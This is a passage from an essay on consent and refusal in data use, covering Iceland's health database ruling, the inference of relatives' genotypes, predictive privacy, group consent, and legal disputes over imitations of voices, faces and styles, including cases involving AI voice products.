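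The Act gave people no right to fill in the form for a dead relative. In February 2000 the guardian of Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir, a teenager whose father had died in 1991, asked the Medical Director of Health to keep the father's records out of the database. The director refused, and Ragnhildur sued.

In *Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir vs. The State of Iceland* (2003), the Icelandic Supreme Court upheld a woman's right to keep her dead father's records out of the database. She could not refuse on his behalf, because personal rights lapse at death unless a statute preserves them. But she could refuse on her own behalf, because his records might show hereditary characteristics that she shared, and the state had offered no expert evidence to the contrary. The judges accepted that encryption could hide identity numbers, but a person's age, town, marital status, education and job, together with a disease,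 might still identify them. The Act didn't require these details to be left out or specify what users of the database would see, and the judges held that supervision by committees could not make up for a vague law.

Guðmundsdóttir won because she had a privacy interest in her father's file and the law protected that interest badly. The ruling was narrower than a rejection of presumed consent, which is how some accounts, including Gitter (2019), in *The Ethics of Big Data in Genomics*, describe it. Parliament could still allow a private company to build such a database without consent if it did its utmost to make the data untraceable, according to *Judgment on the Health Sector Database*, a summary by Persónuvernd, Iceland's data protection authority.

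Gertz worries that if a daughter has a say because she shares half her DNA with her father, she might also demand that a living father opt out. Grandchildren, who share a quarter, might do the same, and if Icelanders are as genetically alike as deCODE said, every Icelander might object to any other taking part. The last step seems wrong, because what matters is how much one person's file changes the estimate for another. A parent who carries a rare variant gives a child a one in two chance of carrying it, and a grandparent gives a grandchild one in four, but a random neighbour's file barely changes the estimate. The living father is a harder case, but he can speak for himself, and his wish to contribute would weigh against his daughter's interest. There was no such competing wish in Guðmundsdóttir's case, and two of her father's sons had agreed in writing to the lawsuit.

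deCODE never built the database. It blamed the ruling, which Greely (2012), in *Amgen Buys DeCODE*, suspects was an excuse. The judges had already remarked that nobody had started compiling the data and that perhaps nobody would, and several doctors had said they would not hand over their patients' files.

### How a laboratory estimates a genotype

deCODE turned to volunteers, and by 2013 it had DNA from more than 120,000 of them. It also found a way to study their relatives. A *genotype* is the pair of versions of a gene that a person carries, one from each parent. A parent passes on one of the two at random to each child, so a laboratory that knows the family tree can work out the chances for people it has never tested.

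Suppose Mara's mother has one copy of a rare variant that causes disease even when the other copy is normal. Mara's chance of having inherited it is 1/2. Now suppose Mara has one child, who volunteers for a study and turns out not to have it. There are two ways this could have happened:

- Mara carries the variant and passed on her other copy: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
- Mara does not carry it, so the child could not get it from her: 1/2 × 1 = 1/2.

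Because the child does not have the variant, Mara's chance of being a carrier is 1/4 divided by (1/4 + 1/2), or 1/3. A second child without the variant would lower it to 1/5. If the child had the variant and the father did not, Mara would almost certainly carry it, since the only other explanation would be a new mutation. If one person in a thousand carries the variant, her chance would be about 99.9 per cent even if nobody had tested the father.

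The estimate of 1/3 uses only the one gene. A laboratory with DNA from both the grandmother and the child can update it, still with nothing from Mara, by also comparing the DNA around that gene. If the child's copy came from Mara's father, it doesn't show which copy Mara got from her mother, and her chance goes back to 1/2. If it matches the grandmother's normal copy, Mara must have inherited that one, and her chance drops to almost zero.

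Relatives' DNA sometimes reveals with certainty which versions of a gene a person carries. *Imputing Parental Genotypes Through Mendelian Imputation* (Van de Weijer, Bassett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a brother and sister, one with two copies of version A and the other with two copies of version a. Each parent must have given an A to one child and an a to the other, so both parents have one of each.

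deCODE worked in two steps. It read the complete genomes of about 2,500 volunteers and used them to fill in gaps for the other volunteers, whom it had tested more cheaply at selected points. Gitter reports 99 per cent accuracy for this step. The company then used its family trees to extend the estimates to volunteers' close relatives, about 200,000 living Icelanders and 80,000 dead ones, none of whom had agreed.

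The second step is much less accurate for any one person, but it still helps research. If 1,000 people each have a one in two chance of carrying a variant, and 40 per cent of carriers and 10 per cent of everyone else get a certain disease, about 25 per cent of the 1,000 will have it. A researcher who sees 25 per cent instead of 10 can tell that the variant matters without knowing who carries it. The researcher still needs medical records to know who is ill.

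### The 2013 ruling and the compromise

In 2012 deCODE planned to link relatives' estimated genotypes to surgery codes and prescriptions at Iceland's National Hospital. On 28 May 2013 the data protection authority refused, ruling that the relatives had to consent, and gave the company until November to show that they had. Yandell, in *Nordic Gene Study Requires Consent*, quotes Stefánsson's reply that the estimates were "just conjectures about people, hypotheses", since deCODE had not sequenced anyone's DNA without permission. By then deCODE had published six papers using the method in leading journals.

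In November deCODE confirmed that it had deleted its stored estimates for people who had not consented, and proposed a different procedure. A computer would generate each estimate, use it in a statistical calculation and discard it, all in a split second. Nobody would see the estimates, and only results that could not be traced to individuals would remain. The authority did not object. *Sequence variants from whole genome sequencing a large group of Icelanders* (Gudbjartsson, Sulem and colleagues, 2015) describes this procedure in its methods. The study used the illnesses of volunteers' close relatives and averaged over the relatives' possible genotypes "without the genotypes being kept in storage". *The genetic architecture of fibromyalgia across 2.5 million individuals*, a later study that draws on deCODE's data, also estimated relatives' genotypes to enlarge its sample.

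### Is refusing a test also refusing an inference?

Those who think Mara's refusal covers the estimate as well as the test can argue as follows:

1. Mara refuses a genetic test because she doesn't want a company to find out whether she carries the variant.
2. Her mother's and child's results can tell the company nearly the same thing.
3. What she objects to is the company having this information about her, however it gets it.
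4. So her refusal of the test also covers the inference.

The first premise isn't true of everyone, since some people refuse tests because they dislike needles or doubt the laboratory, and an estimate would not bother them. Where it is true, the argument is strong. Van de Weijer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about parents whose genotypes researchers reconstruct. If only one parent is missing, they argue, the result plainly belongs to that person and researchers need that person's consent. If both are missing, the siblings' DNA usually yields only a combined figure for the two parents, which describes no actual person. They also reject inaccuracy as an excuse, since a wrong estimate attached to someone's name can harm that person as much as a correct one.

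Calling such inferences "conjectures", as Stefánsson does, therefore doesn't answer the objection, because an insurer who raises Mara's premium over her one in three chance of a disease is acting on a conjecture. But two other objections narrow the conclusion.

Mara's mother may tell her doctor, a researcher or the newspapers about her own genetic variant. If Mara's refusal forbade this, Mara would have control over her mother's body and history. The same goes for Mara's brother and his test. Van de Weijer and colleagues consider a version of this argument in which a child's consent covers the half of the parent's genotype that the child inherited. They answer that hardly anyone who gives a sample knows that researchers can reconstruct a parent's genotype from it. Even a well-informed relative can give away only her own data, so Mara's mother can consent to a file on herself but not to one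 on Mara.

The other objection is that general findings are not about any particular person. If a study shows that carriers of a variant have a 40 per cent risk of a disease, this may turn out to be true of Mara, but the researchers have not said anything about her. A right to stop them publishing the finding would give her a veto over common knowledge, which nobody should have.

Under both objections, Mara still has a claim when someone combines the general finding with her relatives' results and applies the answer to her. Her refusal covers entering "probable carrier" in her file, or using that label to decide what to offer her, because these are uses of information about her. It does not cover learning that carriers have a 40 per cent risk, which is research on a population.

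deCODE's fleeting estimates fall close to this line. The computer does work out Mara's chance, but nobody learns it and nothing happens to her because of it, so the estimate itself seems acceptable. Gitter, in *Use of Estimated Data Should Require Informed Consent*, accepts that privacy may be safe because the estimates are unreliable for any one person, but argues that people may have moral or religious reasons not to take part at all. That objection has more force against the other half of the calculation, the relatives' illnesses. Mara's diagnosis comes from her own life and her own doctor, and a researcher who uses it has used her data even if the estimate disappears a moment later.

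Discarding the estimates does not remove the ability to make them. In 2015 deCODE could identify Icelanders with a dangerous variant of the BRCA2 gene, including people it had never tested. Stefánsson wanted to warn the roughly 1,200 women who carried it. Their risk of breast or ovarian cancer was above 80 per cent, and many could greatly reduce it by surgery. A government committee refused to allow this, saying that people have a right not to know such things. Petrone (2018), in *DeCode Begins BRCA2 Mutation Service in Iceland*, reports that on the day the committee published its opinion, the company opened a website where Icelanders could ask for their own result. Those without a genotype on file could send a sample. About 5,000 people had registered by July 2018.

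Stefánsson called the committee's view "merciless", and most of the women would probably have wanted to be told. Someone who refused research, or never heard of it, has not refused a warning. But a letter that offers information only to carriers reveals the result before they can choose whether to know it. Writing to every adult to ask whether they want to know would avoid this, and would also reach more people than a website does.

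Van de Weijer and colleagues distinguish people who are missing from a study because they died, were never contacted, didn't reply, refused, or agreed and then withdrew. UK Biobank, a large British health study, invited 9.2 million people and enrolled about 500,000, but its published figures don't separate those who didn't reply from those who refused. A researcher who reconstructs a missing father's data may therefore be reconstructing data about someone who refused, which is easy to avoid only if the study keeps a list of refusals.

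### Inferences from strangers

Companies can often infer things about a refuser without data from relatives, because people who resemble each other in one way tend to resemble each other in others. In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014), Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum call the result the "tyranny of the minority". When a few people agree to disclose something, they expose everyone who shares their more visible traits. In their example, the American retailer Target wanted to know which customers were pregnant, so it studied the purchases of women who had signed up for its baby registry and looked for the same patterns among other shoppers.

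Suppose that 2 per cent of 10,000 customers are pregnant, and that 60 per cent of pregnant customers and 3 per cent of the rest buy a certain mix of products. Then 120 pregnant customers and 294 others buy that mix, so a customer who buys it has a 29 per cent chance of being pregnant, up from 2 per cent. Guessing that these customers are pregnant would be wrong for most of them, but it is accurate enough for sending adverts, and a woman who has told nobody she is pregnant may receive baby coupons in the post.

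Once enough people have agreed to share their data, everyone else's refusal has little effect on what a company can infer about them. If one woman leaves a retailer's baby registry, the retailer can still learn from the others what pregnant customers tend to buy. In 2010 Alan Mislove and colleagues showed that researchers could infer some attributes of Facebook users with high accuracy when only 20 per cent of users had revealed theirs.

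The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff proposes to protect people when a company applies a model to them. In a 2021 paper, Mühlhoff defines a violation of *predictive privacy* as using data from many other people to predict sensitive information about a person, without her knowledge or against her will, when the prediction can affect how people treat her. Mühlhoff calls the step from a statistic about the people in the training data to a claim about one individual the "prediction gap". Even if everyone in the training data consented and the data is anonymous, the person the prediction is about has still not consented to it.

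The same distinction between populations and individual records applies well beyond genetics. A company does nothing to Mara by training a model to detect depression from volunteers' speech, but it does affect her if it runs the model on her broadcasts and sells the score to her employer.

Applied too broadly, the principle would forbid ordinary, prudent estimates, such as a doctor's estimate of a patient's risk from age and family history or a lender's estimate of whether a borrower will repay. Some of these estimates serve the person's interest or are part of something she requested, and a patient who asks for a diagnosis can hardly object to the inference. The hard cases are those where she asked for something else, as when she applies for a job and the employer uses her application to predict her health. Her refusal should count in such cases, but she can refuse only if someone tells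 her about the prediction.

European law already protects some inferences. In 2022 the EU's top court considered a Lithuanian rule that required an ethics commission to publish the names of officials' partners online. A partner's name can reveal an official's sexual orientation, and the court held that data from which others can deduce a sensitive fact get the same special protection as the fact itself.

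### Messages that a friend hands over

Contacts can also pass on what the refuser herself wrote. An *AI agent* is a program that carries out tasks for its user, such as sorting email, and it needs access to the user's accounts to do so. If Mara's brother connects one to his inbox, it can read everything she has emailed him about their mother's illness, and she may never find out.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies on behalf of the EU, addressed AI training on private messages in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* of 4 December 2026. Several unnamed companies had planned to train AI models on data that their agents took from private messages, but committed not to after talks with the commission. The commission called such training a serious intrusion into the private lives of users and non-users,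 and incompatible with the GDPR. It also obtained commitments from several companies not to train on health data and other specially protected categories, and those talks continue.

The brother's consent covers much less here than it does for his genetic test, because the messages, unlike the test, are partly hers, and she sent them to him and not to a developer. Under contextual integrity, a program that reads her email to draft his reply is close to what she might expect, like a secretary opening his letters. Training a model on it sends her words to a recipient and for a purpose that neither of them had in mind when she wrote.

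The Irish commitments concern only training. An agent may still read the messages, and the GDPR still applies to what the companies do with them. The regulator also reminds people that they can opt out of training, but that right, like the right to object, does little for people who don't know what is happening to their data. A ban on this kind of training protects people like Mara far better.

### When a group refuses

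The argument that general findings are not about anyone works for a population of millions but is weak for a small, named group, because people will take whatever researchers publish about the group as a fact about each member.

The Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people, live in the Grand Canyon in Arizona. Diabetes was common among them, and from 1990 members gave blood to Arizona State University researchers studying the disease. The consent form mentioned the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders". Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancestry, and concluded that its ancestors had come from Asia. The Havasupai believe that they originated in the canyon, and see this as the basis of their rights there. Carletta Tilousi, a member who had given blood, learned of this research at a doctoral student's presentation in 2003. The tribe banned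 the university's staff from its land and sued. In 2010 the university paid $700,000 to 41 members and returned the samples.

Van de Weijer and colleagues cite the case as an example of research that went beyond what people had agreed to. It ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the consent form's broad wording covered the later studies. The geneticist who led the project maintained that it did. But part of the complaint would remain even if every donor had agreed to ancestry research, because members who never gave blood also had a stake in what scientists announced about the tribe's origins.

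In 2010 geneticists published the genomes of four men from Namibia who belonged to the San, hunter-gatherer peoples of southern Africa. The men had agreed to take part, but San organisations complained that nobody had consulted them and that the paper contained details they found private and demeaning. In 2017 San leaders in South Africa issued a code of ethics that asks researchers to involve the community from the design of a project onwards.

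The CARE Principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, apply a similar demand to data in general. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The alliance wrote the principles to complement the FAIR principles, which many scientists use to try to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE adds the question of whether the people a dataset describes should have a say in who reuses it. The CARE Principles are not binding by themselves, but archives and funders can write them into their conditions.

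Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster owned by Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, has put such control into practice. In 2018 it asked people to read phrases aloud in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and in ten days collected about 300 hours of speech, enough to train a speech recogniser. It has declined to sell the recordings to outside companies. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and allows uses that benefit Māori.

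In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on audio from the web, including more than a thousand hours of te reo Māori. Te Hiku objected that OpenAI had not asked the people whose language it was. The broadcaster had kept control of its own recordings, but they were no longer the only source. Its claim to them is as good as any archive's, and better than most, because the speakers gave the recordings on those terms. A claim over every recording of the language is harder to defend on grounds of property or privacy, and depends on the kind of argument Simpson makes for Kahnawake, that a people whose language the state once suppressed should decide what becomes of it.

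### Who speaks for a group, and what it owes dissenters

The CARE Principles assign authority to Indigenous peoples but don't specify which body within each people exercises it. The answer is clear for the Havasupai, whose elected council already makes decisions for the tribe, so a researcher who wants to study the tribe as a group should ask the council. A body is in a good position to refuse for a group if it existed before the dispute, its members can replace its leaders, and the data fall within its existing responsibilities. The broadcaster Te Hiku meets the last condition for its recordings, but it doesn't represent all speakers of Māori, so a developer can't settle the matter for the whole language by signing a contract with it.

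Many groups that matter to AI developers, such as carriers of a BRCA2 variant or people whose shopping resembles that of pregnant women, have no elected leader or other body that can consent or refuse for them. A patients' association can advise a developer and warn it about harm, but neither its consent nor its refusal binds patients who never joined. Protection for these groups has to come from general rules about what companies may predict. In families, relatives can take part in decisions, as two of Henrietta Lacks's do on the HeLa panel, but no family member has authority over the others' data.

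Even a legitimate council can't consent in a member's place. If the council approves a study and a member refuses, her blood and records stay out of it. The case is more difficult when the council refuses and a member wants to take part. Forbidding her would give the group the control over her body that Mara lacks over her mother's. The Navajo Nation's 2002 moratorium on genetic research applied within its jurisdiction, and Navajo people living elsewhere could still join studies as individuals.

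That division seems right, with one addition. A member who volunteers gives researchers data about herself, but not permission to publish a paper on the origins or illnesses of the Navajo. A scientist who recruits a few willing members in a city to get around the council's refusal treats the group the way an insurer treats Mara when it uses her mother's test. The member's data can go into a general study of diabetes that doesn't name the tribe in its results.

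## Substitutes for a person who refused

A developer that can't have one person's data usually looks for a substitute, and most of the time nobody should object. If Mara won't lend her voice, the developer can license a collection of professional readings or pay people to read aloud, and so use other voices with their owners' permission. If her refusal ruled that out, anyone a company approached could block its product. But a developer can also choose a substitute to get from someone else exactly what the first person refused to give, as when a scientist recruits a few willing Navajo in a city to get around their council. American entertainers were suing over such substitutes decades before AI could imitate anyone.

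### Sound-alikes in advertising

In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam was making nineteen television commercials for Ford that used popular songs of the 1970s. It wanted the original singers but failed to get them in ten cases and used imitators instead. When it called Bette Midler's manager, he asked whether this was for a commercial and said, "We are not interested." The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years. It played her Midler's record of "Do You Want To Dance" and told her to sound as much like it as possible. Friends of Hedwig's who saw the commercial thought they were hearing Midler.

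The agency had a licence for the song and used neither Midler's name nor her picture. The trial judge compared the defendants to "the average thief" but found no law against what they had done. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988). The judges held that nobody can copyright a voice, and that California's likeness statute didn't help Midler because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. But they found that California's judge-made law also protects a person's identity against commercial use, and wrote that "to impersonate her voice is to pirate her identity". They limited the ruling to cases where a seller deliberately imitates the distinctive and widely known voice of a professional singer. Midler was eventually awarded $400,000, according to *J385*, a University of Oregon course page on communication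 law.

The court treated the agency's request and Midler's refusal as evidence of what the agency wanted. It asked why the agency had approached her, and then coached an imitator, if her voice was worth nothing to it. The court did not hold that the agency wronged her by disregarding her refusal, and her right existed without the request or the refusal, which fits the waiver view.

It also deals with the worry that companies would learn not to ask. The singer Tom Waits refused on principle to do commercials and said so in interviews. In 1988 the agency Tracy-Locke wrote a radio advert for Doritos corn chips in the style of a Waits song that parodies advertising. The agency never asked him to sing it. Its executive producer had once approached him about Diet Coke, and recalled that "you never heard anybody say no so fast in your life". The agency auditioned singers and chose Stephen Carter,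 who had spent ten years perfecting an imitation of Waits.

The producer was worried enough about Carter's imitation of Tom Waits to record a second version of the Doritos commercial with a different singer. On the day of release, the agency explained the legal risk to Frito-Lay, which still chose Carter's version. A jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the imitation, and the Ninth Circuit upheld both awards in *Tom Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc* (1992). The trial judge had told the jurors that people who knew Waits's voice had to have believed he was singing, and that merely being reminded of him was not enough.

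### Crispin Glover's face

Crispin Glover played George McFly, the hero's father, in the 1985 film *Back to the Future*, but he and the studio, Universal, could not agree on a sequel. Rossen, in *When Crispin Glover Was Replaced by a Lookalike*, reports that Glover allegedly asked for $1 million, while Glover has said that Universal's first offer was $150,000 and that he also disliked the first film's ending. Such a refusal is partly about the price, but it still counts as a refusal because Universal had no permission on any terms.

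The studio hired Jeffrey Weissman, an actor who had done impersonations. It used a mould of Glover's face, made for his ageing make-up in the first film, to shape the pieces that made Weissman look like him. It also mixed in a few close-ups of Glover from the original footage. Many viewers thought Glover had come back, and he still complains that people blame him for Weissman's acting. He sued in 1990. Universal replied that it owned the character of George McFly and was only continuing it. They settled for $760,000, with no admission of wrongdoing. The settlement set no precedent, although SlashFilm's *The Legal Drama You Didn't See Behind The Scenes* calls the lawsuit precedent-setting.

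Glover has said that he would not have minded if Universal had simply hired another actor. The same sequel recast the hero's girlfriend, replacing Claudia Wells with Elisabeth Shue, without making Shue up to look like Wells. Universal was entitled to recast George McFly, but not to make another actor look like Glover.

### Scarlett Johansson and "Sky"

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a more fluent speaking version of ChatGPT, with a voice it called Sky. Many listeners thought it sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had played a computer system in the 2013 film *Her*. On the day of the demonstration Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted the single word "her". Johansson then said, in a statement that Quartz published in full, that Altman had asked her the previous September to be the voice of ChatGPT, that she had declined for personal reasons, and that he had asked again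 two days before the demonstration.

This case resembles Midler's, but the order of events was different. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), casting directors called for actors on 10 May 2023 and received more than 400 submissions within a week. The five chosen actors recorded in June and July. Altman first spoke to Johansson on 11 September, about becoming a sixth voice. The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show* supports this with documents, interviews and the actress's original voice test, which sounded identical to Sky. The actress's agent said that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film.

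At NPR's request, speech researchers at Arizona State University compared Sky's voice with those of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's was closer to it than 98 per cent of them, according to NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024). Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell scored closer still in some of the models, and the researchers concluded that Sky and Johansson were "similar but likely not identical". The expert in IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match* (2024) also found no match.

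Sky's voice was closer to Johansson's than those of 98 per cent of the 600 actresses, which leaves about a dozen who were at least as close. Suppose any new voice has a 2 per cent chance of being that close to a given star. If there are 50 stars and the chances are independent, the chance that it is that close to at least one of them is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. So a company that casts a pleasant voice will often find that it sounds like somebody famous. But Sky sounded like the star OpenAI had asked, and the chance of that is still only 2 per cent on these figures. Taste may explain the match, since people who like one warm, comforting voice tend to like others. The casting brief asked for a warm and charismatic voice, and Johansson says Altman thought hers would be comforting.

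On this evidence, OpenAI did not cast Sky to get around Johansson's refusal. Altman's post is harder to defend, because it encouraged people to hear Johansson in a product she had declined to voice. The remedy was to stop hinting, but OpenAI withdrew the voice instead. The company had promised to pay its actors for as long as their voices were in use, so the withdrawal may have cost Sky's actress money. She said the backlash felt personal, "being that it's just my natural voice", and that people who knew her well had never compared her to Johansson.

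### David Greene and NotebookLM

Google's NotebookLM turns documents into a chatty podcast with two synthetic hosts. David Greene presented the American radio programme *Morning Edition* until 2020. In autumn 2024 a former colleague emailed him to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google. He hadn't, and nobody had asked him to. He sued in January 2026, alleging in *Greene v. Google* (2026) that Google used copies of his voice to train the product.

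Google replies that the male voice comes from a professional actor whom it paid. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *He spent decades perfecting his voice* (2026) reports that Greene's side commissioned a forensic comparison, which gave 53 to 60 per cent confidence that his voice was used in training. The forensic firm calls that relatively high for a comparison between a person and a machine, but it is thin evidence on its own. Listeners online have also named other podcasters as the source, which is at least as consistent with a common broadcasting style as with a copy of one man. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, expects the case to depend on whether a jury hears Greene or an "archetypal anchorperson's tone and delivery".

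Google moved the case to federal court, but in July 2026 the judge there sent it back to the Californian courts. According to *Google suffers another legal setback* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026), the judge found that federal copyright law doesn't displace Greene's claims because they concern the voice that comes out of the product. In October the state judge rejected Google's argument that the complaint failed in law even if every allegation was true (Coats, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

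Most voice actors aren't as widely known as Greene, and Californian law on imitation gives them little protection. Two lesser-known actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued the AI company Lovo in New York in 2024. They say it bought recordings from them through a freelancing website, assuring Lehrman that his were for academic research, and then sold synthetic copies of their voices under invented names. In July 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead, partly because New York's statute protects people who aren't famous. Book narrators and others have brought similar suits over AI training against Google and Meta, which asked federal judges to dismiss them, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

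### Four questions about a replacement

Did someone choose the replacement because it resembles the person who refused? Did someone build it from that person's material? Would an audience take it for that person? And does it displace that person, by taking work or customers away? The cases combine the answers in different ways:

| | Chosen for the resemblance? | Built from the person's material? | Taken for the person? | Displaces the person? |
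|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midler | Yes | No, though the imitator studied her record | By some listeners | No, since she did no commercials |
| Waits | Yes | No | Yes, the jury found | No, for the same reason |
| Glover | Yes | Yes, the face mould and old footage | By many viewers | Only from a part he had turned down |
| Johansson | Probably not | No | By many listeners | No |
| Greene (whom nobody asked) | Google denies it | Google denies it | By some listeners | Unclear |

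The table shows that a claim doesn't require displacement. Midler won even though, as the court noted, Ford did not compete with her. A claim doesn't require use of the person's material either, since Hedwig did the singing herself. But the table can't show what each answer contributes by itself. To see that, it helps to start with an innocent replacement and change one thing at a time.

Suppose that after Mara refuses, the developer advertises for a clear, friendly voice and hires an actor called Ines. If Ines sounds nothing like Mara, the developer uses only Ines's recordings, and Mara's job is safe, then Mara has no complaint.

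Suppose the developer hired Ines because someone wrongly thought she sounded like Mara, and no listener has ever connected the two. The developer behaved shabbily but took nothing from Mara. She might reasonably think less of the developer, but it would be odd to make it pay her for a failed imitation.

Suppose instead that the developer trains its system on Mara's broadcasts and then shifts the pitch and accent until nobody could recognise her. No one is deceived, but she has a complaint because the developer is using the recordings she declined to give. The strength of her complaint depends on her claim to the recordings, which is weak if the station owns them. Hedwig also learned from a recording, as a defender of the developer may point out, and no court objected to her listening. But the agency had to hire her and could use only what she sang, whereas a voice model will speak any sentence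 for any number of customers, and there is no performer who can decline the next job.

The natural match is the hardest case. The developer chose Ines from an open audition and used nothing of Mara's, yet patients keep thanking Mara for her help. Ines should still keep the job. Otherwise the better-known of any two people with similar voices would own both, and Ines, who has just as good a claim to hers, would lose her living because Mara went into radio first. But the developer now knows that patients wrongly think the voice is Mara's, and it can easily correct them by naming the actor or by having the assistant introduce itself as a synthetic voice that isn't Mara's. If it lets the mistake continue because patients trust Mara, the case begins to look like Midler's.

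Finally, suppose that Ines sounds nothing like Mara, but the assistant is so popular that the station drops its presenters. Mara is worse off, but so is every other presenter, including those nobody asked. Their job losses are a good reason for bargaining, retraining or taxes, but they don't breach Mara's refusal, because declining a job doesn't entitle her to stop others from taking it. Displacement matters more if the assistant was trained on her own recordings, because it then adds to a complaint she already has.

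Using the refuser's material can therefore be wrong even without any of the other three. Deliberate resemblance becomes wrong when it succeeds, and accidental resemblance creates a duty to correct the mistake. American courts have sometimes gone further. The game-show hostess Vanna White won $403,000 from Samsung over an advert showing a robot in a wig, gown and jewellery, although nobody could have mistaken the robot for her. That seems too generous, because it lets her sue over an allusion.

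The developer's motives are the hardest thing to prove, and a recorded refusal makes innocent motives look doubtful. A company that has been turned down can protect itself and the next actor by keeping the people who know about the refusal out of the casting. OpenAI did something close to this, perhaps without meaning to. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, made the final choice of voices and told NPR that she didn't know what Johansson sounded like until people began comparing Johansson's voice with Sky's.

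### Union rules and likeness laws

SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, struck for 118 days in 2023, partly over AI, and its contract with the film and television studios draws distinctions much like these. A *digital replica* is a recognisable computer version of a real performer. A studio that makes one from existing material, without employing the performer, must still get the performer's consent, based on a reasonably specific description of the use. The definition covers an asset only if it gives the impression of that performer and the studio intends it to, so it combines the questions about choice and audience.

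A *synthetic performer* is a computer-made character that looks human but isn't recognisable as anyone in particular. Studios may use one, but if it takes a role that a human would have played, they must notify the union and bargain over it. The contract sensibly leaves displacement to the union, as no single actor can complain of it. If somebody prompts an image generator with an actor's name and the result has that actor's recognisable eyes, nose, mouth or ears, the studio also needs that actor's consent.

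In September 2025 a London company presented Tilly Norwood, a synthetic "actress". The actors' union objected that the program behind her had learned from the work of countless performers without permission or pay. The union's contract does not settle that complaint, because Norwood is not supposed to look like any of them. The contract ran until 30 June 2026. Before the talks on its successor, the union suggested a fee for using synthetic performers, which the press nicknamed the "Tilly tax". Such a fee would make human actors less expensive by comparison, but it would not give an actor who refused any control over training.

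The union's 2025 video game contract, which followed a strike of almost a year, lets performers suspend their consent to new material made with their replicas during a strike. Without that clause, companies could keep using an actor's replica to make new material while the actor was on strike.

Union contracts bind only the companies that sign them, and OpenAI's casting call for the ChatGPT voices asked for non-union actors. Legislators have therefore proposed rules for everyone. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects both a person's actual voice and simulations of it, so it covers imitations like the one of Midler's voice, which California's statute did not. In Congress, the NO FAKES bill would give every American a right against realistic computer-generated replicas of their voice or appearance, with exceptions for news, satire and parody. Senators introduced it in 2024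 and again in April 2025. They will have to reintroduce it if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The bill's test is whether a replica is readily identifiable as a particular person, regardless of how it was made, so it could reach a voice built without any of that person's recordings. That helps Mara, but people could still dispute whether the bill covers a voice that comes from a consenting actor and happens to sound like a star. A good law would state expressly that the actor may keep using that voice.

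Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to add a similar right to the country's copyright act from 31 March 2026. Anyone could object to the sharing of realistic digital imitations of their face, voice or other personal characteristics, and the right would last until fifty years after their death. Parody and satire would stay legal. Danish ministers presented this as a right to one's own body and voice, though the draft is mostly about deepfakes on social media. It would not stop a company from training a model on somebody's recordings if the company never released an imitation.

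### Imitating a style

A voice identifies a person more or less directly, while a style of painting or writing does so less reliably. Copyright generally protects particular works, not the style in which they are made. The distinction between voice and style was already hard to apply after Midler's victory. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the guitarist Carlos Santana had sued over an imitation of his playing in a beer advert and settled out of court, and that the singer Chris Isaak objected to a similar guitar part in a car advert. A guitar tone is arguably a musician's voice, but students also learn to copy it.

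In 2022, users of image generators put the name of the Polish fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski into tens of thousands of prompts, and Rutkowski complained that searches for his work were bringing up pictures he hadn't made. The same year, somebody fine-tuned a generator on 32 drawings by the illustrator Hollie Mengert and published the model under her name. Mengert had not agreed, and she pointed out that she could not have given permission for some of the drawings because she had made them for clients such as Disney.

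The strongest argument against giving artists a right to their style is that artists learn by imitating. If the first painter to work in a certain way could refuse everyone else, Braque and Picasso would have had to settle who held the rights to Cubism. Large studios would probably end up holding most of these rights and could use them even against their own former animators. Nobody knows how to draw the boundary of a style either. The US Copyright Office recommended a federal law on digital replicas in 2024 but advised against including style in it.

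Imitating an artist used to take another artist years, and that person had limited hours, but this is no longer so. In a 2025 experiment by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon, trained writers and AI models wrote passages in the manner of well-known authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human passages when the models had only instructions and examples. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the model's passages for both style and quality. The median cost was $81 per author, which the researchers estimated was 99.7 per cent less than a professional writer would charge.

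This shows that style can be where displacement is greatest, but the displacement depended on the author's own books, without which the imitations were poor. An author who refuses can therefore object to the fine-tuning, and to the use of her name to sell the result, without claiming to own a style. These objections protect most of what is worth protecting, and they don't restrict a person, such as a student, who reads the books and writes something similar. They don't help an artist whose work a general model has already absorbed, and in those cases developers have relied on filters. OpenAI's image generator, for instance, refuses requests for the style of a living artist, though in 2025 it allowed the style of a studio, and imitations of Studio Ghibli spread widely online. These filters apply when somebody types a prompt, so they don't require developers to ask permission before training.

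### What clean substitutes cost

Developers often say they need material whose owners have not agreed to its use. This is hard to believe for voices, since OpenAI's casting directors had 400 applicants in under a week. The claim is more plausible for text, and researchers have tested it by training models only on writing that is out of copyright or openly licensed.

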